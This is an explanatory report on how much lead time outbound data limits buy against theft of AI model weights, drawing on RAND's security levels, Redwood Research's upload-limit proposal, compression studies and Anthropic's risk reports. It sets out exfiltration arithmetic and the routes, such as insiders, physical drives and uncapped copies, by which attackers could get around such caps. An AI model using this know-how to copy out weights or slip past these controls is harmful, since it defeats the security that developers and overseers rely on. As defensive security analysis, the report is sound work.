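# How much time outbound data limits buy against theft of AI model weights

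## What an outbound limit does and what counts as lead time

The weights of an AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude are the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does with any text it receives. Together they form a very large file. Developers of the most capable models keep their weights secret, partly to protect their investment and partly because a thief could use the model in ways the developer forbids. One defence, which Claude's developer Anthropic has adopted, is an outbound limit, usually called an egress limit by security engineers, which caps how much data may leave the computers that hold the weights. Because the file is so large, copying it out through a narrow enough connection takes time. Specialists disagree about how long it takes in practice and whether the delay helps the defender much.

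### Why a copy is enough, and how big it is

RAND, an American policy research organisation, explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) why it concentrated on weights rather than an AI company's other secrets. All the expensive work goes into producing the weights, including computing that reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a finished copy, a thief needs only computing power and the architecture, which is the layout the weights fit into. RAND put the computing at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The architecture is a much smaller secret that many employees know, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights themselves.

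Stealing the weights lets a thief avoid most of the developer's safeguards. The filters on prompts and answers, the logs and the ability to close an account all depend on the developer's own servers. Refusals trained into the model are copied with the weights, but the thief can train the copy further to remove them, with nobody watching. The developer also cannot recall a stolen copy. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently.

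The size of a model's weight file is the number of parameters times the bytes each one takes up. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) puts frontier weights at hundreds of gigabytes or more. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, takes up about 1.34 terabytes at two bytes per parameter and half that at one byte. The largest closed models are probably bigger. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell, Henniger and colleagues, 2026) assumes about one terabyte. A reader replied by citing Elon Musk's figure of 3 trillion parameters for Grok-3 and Grok-4, or 1.5 to 3 terabytes, and suggested 1 to 10 terabytes as a fair range. Rinberg largely agreed. These estimates for closed models are outsiders' guesses, though Anthropic's February 2026 risk report mentions "multi-terabyte model weights".

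A cap of 100 gigabytes a day allows a little over a megabyte a second. At that rate, sending out a one-terabyte model takes ten days, while a password or an encryption key, which fits in about a kilobyte, takes about a thousandth of a second. Outbound limits can therefore slow the theft of weights, but they do next to nothing to protect the small secrets that most thieves want.

### What the cap does

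The 100-gigabyte figure comes from Rinberg and colleagues, who describe a single wire running out of a machine that holds the weights. An attacker who controls that machine completely still can't take more than 100 gigabytes in a day, no matter how clever they are. The limit is also simple to check, since the code that enforces it might run to fewer than 200 lines, or to none at all if the wire itself is too slow to carry more. A common design lets traffic exceed its usual rate for a while but still caps the day's total.

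Where the limit applies matters as much as its value, and it has to apply at a point that all outbound traffic passes through. In Rinberg's example of a fast theft, an attacker takes over 10,000 servers and has each one leak a ten-thousandth of the file, which is 100 megabytes for a one-terabyte model. If each server had its own allowance of 100 gigabytes a day, the whole theft would take under a minute and a half.

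The limit also can't be lower than what the developer needs to send out. Customers' prompts are inbound and don't count against it, but every answer does. This traffic also slows the thief, because an attacker who took over the entire connection would cut off the customers, and somebody would notice. The usable share is the fraction of permitted traffic that an attacker can use to carry stolen data. With a usable share of 10%, the theft takes ten times as long as it would if the attacker could use all of the permitted traffic.

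A cap on outbound data slows the transfer and also makes an unusual transfer easier to see. An extra terabyte may look like a backup on a connection with plenty of spare capacity, but on a tight connection it has to displace other traffic. Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that security systems can block the traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft, and that having to understand its own outbound flows had improved its detection and response in general. The attacker can respond by taking less at a time, which is harder to detect but slower.

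The most ambitious version caps the total data that can ever leave. In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt proposed limiting everything a model's servers may upload over the model's lifetime to less than the size of the weights. (Exfiltration means copying data out of a system without permission.) Under such a cap, an attacker can't get all the weights out by waiting longer, at least over that connection. A daily cap is much weaker, because 100 gigabytes a day adds up to about 36 terabytes in a year, enough for 36 copies of the one-terabyte model. Greenblatt was unsure whether a developer could work within a lifetime cap, which depends on how much text the model has to produce. He said he was not a security expert, and gave about a 25% chance that the scheme could, fairly cheaply, leave attackers no way to get the weights except by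 breaching the data centre's physical security.

### Stopping a theft and delaying one

Transfer time, T, is how long a full copy of the weights takes to leave at the rate the attacker can actually use. Lead time is the same stretch seen from the defender's side: the time that the limit gives the defender between the start of a transfer and its completion. Not all of it is available for reacting. Some passes before any alarm goes off, and more passes while people work out whether the alarm is real, find someone with the authority to cut the connection, and cut it. That second interval, from the first alarm to the moment the transfer actually stops, is the response time, R. The defender stops the theft only if

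time to the first alarm + R < T.

Suppose T is ten days. If the alarm comes on day two and the response takes a day, the thief gets about three tenths of the file. If the alarm comes on day seven and the response takes four days, the thief has the whole file a day before the response is complete, even though the limit worked as designed and the alarm went off.

Even if no alarm ever comes, the limit means the thief gets the model on day ten instead of day one. This is a different benefit from having time to stop the theft, though people often confuse the two. Time to stop a theft is very valuable if the defender uses it and worthless otherwise. Delaying when the thief gets the model is useful even if the defender does nothing, and how useful depends on how quickly the stolen model goes out of date. A ten-day delay is probably not worth much, but a two-year delay might be worth nearly as much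 as preventing the theft.

Rinberg drew roughly this distinction in a reply to readers. Fast thefts finish before anyone can intervene, intermediate ones take days or weeks, and slow ones take so long, perhaps two years, that newer models have overtaken the stolen one by the time the copy is complete. On this account, the cap turns fast thefts into intermediate ones, which monitoring and response then have to stop.

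*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protection against the most capable states, sets a more ambitious goal for the cap. Its design uses hardware to hold the outbound rate so low that theft isn't feasible on any timescale that matters, even if nobody detects the attempt. This can work because the network it describes has no connection to the outside world and exists mainly for the developer's own research, so fairly little data has to leave the machines holding the weights. The design assumes that the required outputs are much smaller than the model, and the standard states that other controls are necessary if they aren't. A company that serves its best model to millions of customers has much less basis for that assumption.

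How long a theft takes also depends on whether the thief minds being noticed. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a scheme to lengthen theft from minutes and hours to days and years, but that claim is about covert theft. A thief who doesn't mind being noticed can send far more data through the same connection and only has to finish before the defender responds. A defender who quotes only the transfer time for covert theft therefore omits the shorter time that the same cap can allow.

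### The stages of an intrusion

Stealing model weights takes roughly four stages. First, the intruder gets in, and the way in can be mundane. In RAND's account, the breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer, for which a fix had existed for more than two years. Second, the intruder spreads through the network, collecting credentials and permissions, which security engineers call lateral movement. Third, the intruder finds the weights and gains control of an account or program that can read them. Fourth, the intruder copies the weights out.

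Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten notable controls, which act at different points along this path. Entry is harder because staff devices run only approved software and logins require hardware keys. Barriers between networks hinder an attacker's spread. A second employee has to approve requests for access to the weights. The outbound limit applies only at the transfer, as do restrictions on where in the cloud anyone can write the weights.

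A limit therefore neither keeps an intruder out nor detects one who is still exploring the network. The time an intruder spends inside a network before discovery is called dwell time. RAND wrote that most advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled intruders who stay for the long term, last for years before anyone discovers them. The work it cites for this is a study of undisclosed software flaws and the tools that exploit them, a related but different subject. The months an intruder spends in the network before the first byte of the weights leaves are not lead time. A state agency could use them to learn what normal traffic looks like and which alarms exist, without reaching the limit. Whether the limit stops the theft depends on how long the intruder can stay hidden after the transfer begins. If that is longer than T, the limit only delays the theft.

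The limit also covers only data that leaves over the network. Someone could still carry the weights out of the data centre on a hard drive, as Karvonen (2024) points out in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*.

### Which attackers

RAND sorted attacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class each level should withstand. RAND (2026) has since extended the framework to protecting algorithmic insights, which are the methods behind a model rather than its weights.

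| Class of attacker | Examples | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks | SL1: can likely thwart them |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | Individual professional hackers, capable groups on low-priority jobs | SL2: can likely thwart most |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | SL3: can likely thwart them |
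| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in operations that the top states can run more than 100 times a year | SL4: can likely thwart most |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most | SL5: could plausibly claim to thwart most |

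*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) summarises the classes as differing in headcount, knowledge, infrastructure, money and time. An OC2 operation is about one competent person working for several weeks on a budget of up to $10,000, with no existing access to the target, according to the RAND wording quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). For the top class, Thiergart and colleagues give about 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on up to $1 billion. Each class also has all the capacities of the classes before it, so a state can do whatever a criminal gang can.

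"Capable attackers" here means OC4 and OC5, plus insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. RAND put insiders in OC3 alongside criminal gangs because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. That grouping is less helpful for outbound limits, because such an insider starts at or near the third stage of the intrusion and may well know how the cap works.

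Anthropic also excludes these attackers from its own security target. Its February 2026 report excluded sophisticated insiders and state programmes aimed specifically at the company. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the August report kept both exclusions and added that no frontier developer currently meets the bar of protecting against such attackers.

In RAND's lists of recommended measures, hardware-enforced limits on output rate first appear at SL4, the level meant to withstand ordinary state operations. SL4 also includes many other measures, such as isolated storage for the weights and four independent layers of security, so installing output limits is not enough to reach it. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about these limits. Some thought they were extremely useful for preventing theft and would hardly interfere with legitimate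 use, while others thought they didn't work and would severely harm legitimate use.

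## The case that limits turn minutes into weeks

A model's weights take up far more data than the text that customers pay for. In February 2024, Ryan Greenblatt proposed a defence based on that difference in a post for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. He thought the basic idea was already well known and that his contribution was the details. Some of his numbers are now out of date, but the reasoning behind them is still the core of the case for outbound limits.

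### Greenblatt's arithmetic

Greenblatt asked how the amount of text a model has to send out over its working life compares with the size of its weights. If the text is smaller, the developer can cap total uploads below the size of the weights and still serve every customer.

Greenblatt used the economics of training to estimate how many tokens a flagship model writes in its lifetime. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to get the best model from a fixed amount of computing, a developer trains on about 20 tokens for every parameter. A developer also has little reason to spend vastly more on running its best model than on training it, since at some point the money would be better spent training a new one. So the tokens the model processes in its lifetime should be at most ten or a hundred times its training tokens, and may well be fewer. The model reads most of these tokens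 rather than writing them, and those it reads don't count against an outbound limit. Greenblatt concluded that a flagship model might write roughly as many tokens as it has parameters, though he called this ratio the main uncertainty in the proposal.

To show the scale, he worked through an example with a then-hypothetical GPT-6. He took GPT-4's weights to be about a terabyte and assumed that each generation would have ten times as many parameters as the last, which gives GPT-6 weights of 100 terabytes, or 10¹⁴ bytes. Then he supposed that the model writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for every person on earth:

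8 × 10⁹ people × 10⁵ tokens = 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens

8 × 10¹⁴ tokens × 0.1 bits per token = 8 × 10¹³ bits, or about 10¹³ bytes

All eight billion books would take up about 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights. A lifetime cap of 20 terabytes would let every book through, but an attacker who controlled every server could get at most a fifth of the model. Greenblatt later checked his estimate of the total output against a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. He assumed that a tenth of this came from GPT-4 and that usage would grow tenfold with each generation. That gave 2 × 10¹⁴ tokens for six months of GPT-6, a quarter of the figure for the books.

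The result depends heavily on compressing each token to a tenth of a bit. An uncompressed token takes about two bytes, and at that size the books would come to 1,600 terabytes, sixteen times the size of the weights. Greenblatt's method keeps a copy of a weaker model on each side of the capped connection. The weaker model predicts each next token of the strong model's answer. The copy outside can fill in the text it predicts well, so the servers have to send almost nothing except where the prediction is wrong or uncertain. Since one copy sits outside the protected area, the weaker model has to be one whose theft the developer could accept.

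Greenblatt called 0.1 bits per token optimistic. His colleague Fabien Roger tested the idea by training a small model to imitate a larger one and measuring how well it predicted the larger model's answers. Roger got below one bit per token, but 0.1 looked unlikely without further measures, such as training the larger model to write more predictable text. The developer could also cut the traffic in simpler ways, for instance by keeping the model's private reasoning and rejected drafts inside the data centre.

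### Why the cap is hard to beat

A cap on total uploads depends on counting the bytes that pass along a cable, whereas most computer defences depend on complicated software behaving correctly under attack. Greenblatt imagined splitting the optical signal and feeding it to several separate counters, some built from unusual hardware in case an attacker had tampered with the standard kind. Such a counter needs no internet connection, only a screen that staff can read. The developer could also choose cables that physically cannot carry the weights quickly, so the transfer would be slow even if every counter failed.

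Even a highly skilled attacker can't send more data through a cable than its cap allows, which is the proponents' best reason for thinking that a cap works against states as well as criminals. Greenblatt's proposal therefore assumes that the attacker has already taken over the servers.

He also proposed that the developer regularly shuffle the model's neurons to make a slow theft harder to finish. Reordering them in the right way doesn't change what the model computes, but a thief who copies the file in pieces over several weeks ends up with pieces that don't fit together, unless they sort each piece into a standard order before sending it. Sorting the pieces unnoticed might be difficult, and skipping that step would mean sending much more data.

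Greenblatt gave a 25% chance to a cheap and nearly complete defence, and about a 60% chance that serious work on compression and upload limits would produce a useful layer of protection, even without strong guarantees. These are one person's guesses, based on 30 to 50 hours of thinking about the subject. He spent about four hours writing the post and hadn't had security experts review it.

### What has happened to the numbers

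Two of Greenblatt's assumptions now look less favorable to his case. The first is model size. He assumed GPT-6 would be 100 terabytes, but outside estimates from early 2026 put leading models at 1 to 10 terabytes. He later found the strategy somewhat less compelling because developers, OpenAI in particular, had turned to smaller models that do more computing for each answer. He thought this weakened the strategy less than it seemed to, since users don't normally need to receive the extra reasoning.

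The second is the amount of text. A reader of *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* pointed out that Google was processing about a quadrillion tokens a month by July 2025, and guessed that a tenth of them were output. At that rate, 10¹⁴ tokens a month, Google's models could write the book for every person on earth in eight months. The reader's admittedly naive extrapolation to early 2026 was sixteen times higher, which would cut the time to about two weeks. These figures cover all of Google's models, but Greenblatt's argument was only about a developer's best one. He had warned that it would work less well for cheaper models, which developers train to run inexpensively at high volume.

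Even so, his margin is gone, because the eight billion books still come to 10 terabytes under his optimistic compression, while the weights are now 1 to 10 terabytes instead of 100. A lifetime cap smaller than the weights looks out of reach for a model that serves the public at this scale, but remains plausible for one that only a developer's own staff use.

### From minutes to days

For public models, only the daily cap still applies, and it supports a more modest claim. Rinberg described three regimes to readers of *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*: thefts too fast to stop, thefts that take days or weeks, and thefts too slow to matter. The cap moves an attacker from the first regime to the second. Monitoring and response then have to slow the theft until it falls into the third.

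Rinberg assumed that a developer sends out about a terabyte of text a day and that its model is about a terabyte, so a thief could transfer the model in a day under a cap set just above normal traffic. But he counted a trillion tokens at two bytes each as 500 gigabytes, when they come to 2 terabytes. Correcting this raises the daily traffic to 4 terabytes and cuts the transfer time to six hours. However, a developer spreads its traffic over several data centres, and each can have its own cap. The reader estimated that each data centre sends out 1 to 10 terabytes a day, and Rinberg largely agreed. If the weights are also 1 to 10 terabytes, a thief who used the whole of one data centre's allowance would need between about two and a half hours and ten days.

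If the theft takes a day, an alarm in the first hour can stop it, so every monitoring system the developer already runs becomes more useful. Proponents also want schemes like the one in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* to make it harder to hide data in the permitted traffic.

### Shrinking the output to tighten the cap

The cap can't go below the traffic customers need, so lowering it means shrinking that traffic. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) measured how much compression can shrink it. The table shows their compression ratios (compressed size divided by original size) next to the transfer times Rinberg calculated for a one-terabyte model and a terabyte of text per day.

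| What crosses the capped connection | Compression ratio | Transfer time for 1 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|
| The full text | 1 | 1 day |
| The same text, compressed with a general language model | 0.18 | 5 days |
| The same text, compressed with a model adapted to its topic | 0.09 | 10 days |
| A short rewrite of the answer, then compressed | About 0.03 | 20 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.004 to 0.0006 | 250 days, if it worked every time |

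Compression alone doesn't slow a thief at all. These times assume that the developer lowers the cap as the traffic shrinks.

The five-day and ten-day figures are the most solid because the method behind them is lossless, so the customer gets exactly the text the model wrote. Rinberg and colleagues extended Greenblatt's scheme by sorting a large collection of real chatbot conversations by topic and training a small add-on for the compressing model on each of ten topics. The right add-on halved the compressed text's size. In practice a developer would have to choose the add-on before seeing the answer, and choosing from the customer's prompt alone worked almost as well, with a ratio of 0.10. The gain varied with the material, with code and technical text going from 0.28 to 0.10, while role-play and fiction were easy to compress even without an add-on.

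A ratio of 0.09 is about 1.4 bits per token, fourteen times Greenblatt's optimistic figure. At that rate, his eight billion books would total 140 terabytes, which is larger than even the 100-terabyte model he imagined. So the measurements support a tighter daily cap but weaken the case for the lifetime cap.

Rewriting the answer saves more, but it changes what the customer receives. The team asked Claude Opus, Anthropic's large model, to restate its solutions to mathematics and coding problems as briefly as possible. The rewrites were about a quarter of the original length. Without predictable filler, they were harder to compress per character, so the total saving was only about half. Accuracy held up when the team picked the most compressible of several answers, but they didn't test whether the results were as clear or as useful for teaching. Rinberg's figure of 20 days is rounded cautiously,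 since a ratio of 0.03 would give 33.

The 250-day figure comes from a version of the game Twenty Questions. Claude Haiku, a small model outside the protected area, attempts a problem and then asks Opus, which is inside, ten yes-or-no questions about its solution. Opus's servers can work out what Haiku will ask by running their own copy of it, so only the answers have to cross the connection, at one bit each. Haiku then revises its solution. On the easier problem sets, this fixed 23% to 72% of the problems that Haiku had got wrong and Opus could solve. On the harder sets, it fixed 7% to 38%.

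Those results are weaker than they look because Opus received the correct solution along with the questions, which a model in real use wouldn't have. Much of the improvement also came from making Haiku check its work. On primary-school mathematics, Haiku rescued 19% of the problems by answering its own questions and 23% with Opus answering them. On competition mathematics, it did better alone. Rinberg wrote that the scheme isn't ready for production, and the 250-day figure isn't reliable.

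Even the lossless method works only if both copies of the compressing model produce exactly the same predictions, and small numerical differences between machines can garble everything after the first mismatch. The developer also has to pay to run a language model over every answer at both ends. If engineers can solve these problems, a tenfold reduction seems realistic. That would raise the low end of the range from two and a half hours to one day, and the high end from ten days to a hundred. Proponents can fairly say "weeks" for the middle of that range, although a busy service with a small model would still be near the bottom.

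### What Anthropic has put in place

Two of the paper's five authors, Nicholas Carlini and Keri Warr, work at Anthropic, which has used outbound limits since at least May 2025. Anthropic called the limits "preliminary" in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published alongside Claude Opus 4. It said most of the other new measures followed established practices at security-conscious organisations, but singled out the limits as more experimental.

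Anthropic's stated aim was to lower rates over time until stealing the weights before being detected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems. Because that aim includes detection, the company was promising Rinberg's second regime, in which people have time to act, and not that an unnoticed thief would fail.

Anthropic reported benefits that don't depend on the cap ever stopping a thief. Engineers have to understand outbound traffic before they can limit it, and that work improved detection. The limits also made access to the weights easier to monitor. Anthropic saw them as preparation, too, because it might someday have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. A company already used to working with little outbound data would find that change easier.

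In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described the limits more plainly, as making large-scale theft "more time-consuming and detectable", and didn't repeat the hope of making it very difficult. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* still included the limits among its ten listed controls, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which. Neither the May 2025 description nor the February entry gives a rate, so outsiders can't calculate the transfer time or tell how far the limits have tightened since they were preliminary.

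The August report also gave reasons to expect more attempts at theft. Anthropic is closing other ways of getting at its models' abilities, through stricter checks on customers and measures against copying a model by training on its answers, and this makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison. The company also keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, so a cap has to work in more places.

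### A cap that doesn't need an alarm

The strongest version of the case is in the draft SL5 standard of March 2026, which Thiergart and colleagues wrote as an addition to the catalogue of security controls published by NIST, the US standards institute. An existing control in the catalogue, "Prevent Exfiltration", recommends measures such as watching for unusual traffic and regularly testing whether data can get out. The draft adds a limit on outbound bandwidth, enforced in hardware, and says that this prevents theft of the weights "even if attempts go undetected".

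The draft still calls for monitoring, but the cap must work even if the monitoring fails. This design reaches Rinberg's third regime through the cap alone.

The design makes that more believable than it would be for a public service. The weights stay in small groups of machines, which the draft calls Weight Enclaves, that run only approved and cryptographically signed code. The bandwidth limit applies at the edge of each enclave. Outside the enclaves is a larger research network, which has no connection to the outside world. An attacker who slowly moved the weights past the limit would still have to get them out of that network.

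The cap still relies on outputs being much smaller than the model, and the draft leaves the thresholds to be set according to the model's size and the expected attacker. For a 10-terabyte model to take two years to copy, the cap would have to be about 14 gigabytes a day, or about 7 billion uncompressed tokens. That is a lot of text for a research staff to read, but only about a seventieth of the lowest estimate for a public data centre's daily output.

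A research network may not keep its outbound traffic that low, however. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a laboratory close to automating its own AI research, where thousands of copies of a model might be writing code and running experiments. Their draft puts those experiments outside the enclaves, so the model's instructions have to leave through the limited connection. They suggest removing the model's reasoning before an answer leaves, combining results inside the enclave, or sending out only a high-level plan for a less capable model to carry out. They also suggest moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, which saves bandwidth but puts more machines next to the weights.

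The drafters hope to make this level of protection possible by 2028 or 2029. They list OpenAI's security chief and a deputy security chief from Anthropic among the contributors, but note that being listed doesn't imply endorsement. The cap would cause researchers some inconvenience, and it could also interfere with training a model across several sites. Such training moves large amounts of data between sites, and the draft would have developers send anything above the limit on encrypted physical media. The drafters acknowledge that this might make such training infeasible, and they have asked developers for ways around the problem.

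## The case that capable attackers go around the limit

A thief who can't get the weights out through a capped network might bribe a technician, break into a data centre, or find a second copy on a less protected machine. Skeptics of outbound limits argue that a state can choose among many such routes and will take the easiest, so making one harder does little to hinder it.

### What closing one route is worth

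Suppose an attacker has three ways to steal a model. Hacking in and copying the weights out over the network costs $5 million, recruiting an employee to carry a hard drive out costs $12 million, and sending a team to break into the data centre costs $30 million. These figures are invented and include the attacker's time and the risk of getting caught.

With no cap, the attacker uses the network and pays $5 million. The developer then sets a cap that raises the price of the network route to $40 million, so the attacker recruits the employee instead and pays $12 million. The network route became $35 million more expensive, but the theft became only $7 million more expensive. In general:

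added cost of theft = price of the cheapest route with the cap − price of the cheapest route without it

Tightening the cap until the network route costs $80 million would add no further protection. If the employee had cost $4 million from the start, the cap would have added no protection.

But the same reasoning applies to every other defence. If the developer vetted its staff so well that recruiting one cost $50 million, but had no cap, the attacker would still use the network for $5 million. With both the cap and the vetting, the cheapest route is the break-in, and the theft costs $25 million more than it did at first. The argument therefore shows only that a cap adds little protection while an easier route stays open.

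A rich attacker can try more than one route. If each of the three had a 30% chance of success, independently of the others, an attacker who tried them all would get the model 66% of the time. A cap that completely blocked the network route would lower that to 51%.

### How many routes there are

RAND listed 38 "attack vectors" that could help someone steal weights, from unpatched software to military takeover, and found evidence that attackers had already used the vast majority of them. It concluded that strong security against one category of attack doesn't protect an organisation from the others.

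Many of RAND's 38 attack vectors help an attacker get in but don't get around a cap. A thief with a stolen password, for example, still has to send the data through the capped connection. RAND counted a vector as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker needed other vectors to steal them. It didn't sort the vectors by whether they avoid an outbound limit, but its nine categories divide roughly as follows.

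| RAND's category | Vectors | Would the weights still have to pass the cap? |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Yes |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Yes |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Yes |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Not if a less protected copy lies outside the capped systems |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Usually, but a thief who imitates the model from its answers never needs the file |
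| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Not if the thief taps a link that carries the weights between sites |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Not if the thief leaves with a drive |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Usually, unless a supplier holds a copy |
| Human intelligence, such as bribes and planted staff | 5 | Not if the recruit can reach the hardware or an uncapped copy |

The first three categories cover most ordinary hacking, and a thief who uses any of their twelve vectors still has to send a large file out. The skeptics' case therefore rests mainly on the physical and human routes.

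RAND also asked experts to score how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker. Eight of the 38 vectors scored as likely infeasible for amateurs, professional hackers and criminal gangs (OC1 to OC3) but feasible for state operations (OC4 or OC5). These scores assume an average technology company with basic security, so they don't give a state's odds against a leading AI developer. The experts also disagreed more about states than about weaker attackers, and far more about physical, supply-chain and human routes than about hacking. The skeptics are therefore relying on the estimates that experts dispute most, although RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

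A state probably pays less for an attack than outsiders would estimate. RAND pointed out that an agency with a stock of hacking tools pays only the extra cost of using one again, not the full cost of buying or developing it, which someone might estimate at $500,000 for a way to break into the Chrome browser. The same should be true of agents and front companies already in place. The attacker in the SL5 draft has a budget of up to $1 billion, as well as access that the state has built up over decades. In the invented example, all three routes together would cost that attacker $82 million even with the cap in place, less than a tenth of its maximum budget.

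Thiergart and colleagues clearly accept that a capable attacker will try other routes, because most of their draft is about closing them. It calls for buildings based on US rules for rooms that hold classified information, shielding against signals that leak from equipment, and five tiers of staff vetting. Much of this takes years to plan and build. They are also unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help. A developer can introduce a cap much sooner than these other measures. Until they are in place, the cap makes theft harder only by the difference in difficulty between the network route and the next easiest one.

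Some attackers may not need the weights. A state that wants to build its own models could steal training methods, which are small enough to fit through any cap. Someone who only wants to use a model can steal access to it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, contractors at data-labelling companies did this in April 2026. They exploited a flaw to get a key that gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks.

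### The attackers Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which applies to its more capable models, aims to protect the weights against most attackers. The May 2025 version covered activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, the company's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, as well as about ten other groups with comparable resources.

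Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month that it put the protections into effect. The policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May 2025, Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. It defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access.

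The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains why. The main danger the standard addressed was that large numbers of people might get an unguarded model to help them make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. Because the few employees who might be able to steal the model didn't change that risk much, Anthropic saw no need for protection against them. In February 2026, it gave a different but compatible reason, writing that it didn't yet have protection against states and sophisticated insiders, which would take more investment in security than it had made so far.

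Critics also questioned whether Anthropic met the narrower standard. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argued that a promise to withstand corporate espionage teams has to include those of Google, Microsoft and Amazon. These companies run data centres that process Claude's weights, so their staff could reach the machines if an executive approved it. An outbound limit wouldn't stop them from removing a drive. The critic thought such a theft unlikely, with about a 6% chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

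Anthropic staff replied publicly that the company applies ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments. One employee added that the scenario was out of scope anyway, because the policy excluded sophisticated insiders, a term that could include people at partner companies. The critic answered that hardly anyone else would read "insider" that way. The employee later said that people at partner companies who could reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights were in scope after all. The employee had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, but was not responsible for that judgement and did not know all the details. The exchange ended without any evidence for outsiders to check.

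Anthropic hasn't widened the scope in 2026, though it rewrote the policy in February. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the original policy committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. The July 2026 version has no fixed list of controls for future models and describes the company's security plans as public goals rather than hard commitments.

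The July version describes a much higher standard for models that can automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it. Under that standard, developers of such models should have security roughly at RAND's SL4, and controls that bind even their own chief executives. But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. Its own plans for that stage include researching unconventional defences against the best-resourced attackers, and logging all critical development work so that AI can search the logs for signs of insider threats. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company expects models to improve faster than defences, so that attackers become too sophisticated for developers to stop reliably.

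This evidence covers Anthropic's security as a whole and doesn't isolate how much the cap contributes. It does mean that nobody should read the company's use of outbound limits as a claim that the limits stop state attackers.

### Whether forcing attackers onto other routes helps

Proponents can accept that a state has other routes and still want a cap. In Greenblatt's best case, attackers could get the weights only by breaching the data centre's physical security. To carry a drive out of the building, someone has to be there in person, where guards can catch them and police can question them, whereas a hacker can attack many companies from another country. If the cap forces thieves onto routes like this, fewer should succeed, and those who try should run a greater risk of exposure.

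This reply is strong for criminal gangs that operate from abroad. In the invented example, a gang with nobody to recruit, no way into the building and $20 million to spend could afford the network route at $5 million but not at $40 million, so the cap makes the theft impossible for that gang. It would also stop weaker attackers, though few of them would reach the weights. The reply does not hold for insiders who can already reach the hardware, but an insider who can only log in remotely still has to get the file past the cap.

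A cap on outbound data might take a developer off the list of routine targets for ordinary state operations (OC4). The top states run these operations routinely, and placing an agent inside every target would be slow and risky. This argument is plausible but unproven. RAND told its experts to consider whether an attacker would accept the costs and risks of each route, and their answers on physical and human routes still varied widely.

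The reply is weakest against the operations that a state cares about most (OC5). These attackers have agents, money and years to work, so closing the network route hardly reduces the number who can succeed. Using other routes might still raise their risk of exposure, but several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND's analysis also mostly assumes a foreign state acting in secret. A company would have a much harder time if the intelligence services of the country it is based in used the power of the state against it, and fear of exposure would presumably deter them less.

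AI may make a cap on outbound data more important as a defence against weaker attackers. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which describes misuse of the company's models between December 2025 and August 2026, warns that AI lets attackers work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. More people will therefore be able to break into a network, but AI probably helps them less with getting someone into a data centre. If so, there will be more attackers whom a cap can stop, even though the most capable states can still go around it.

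### How tight a cap is worth having

A middle position is that a cap is worth having because it works as an alarm and makes defenders account for outbound traffic, but that it guarantees nothing against state attackers. Anthropic's list of controls and RAND's SL4 both fit this view, since each includes the cap as one defence among many.

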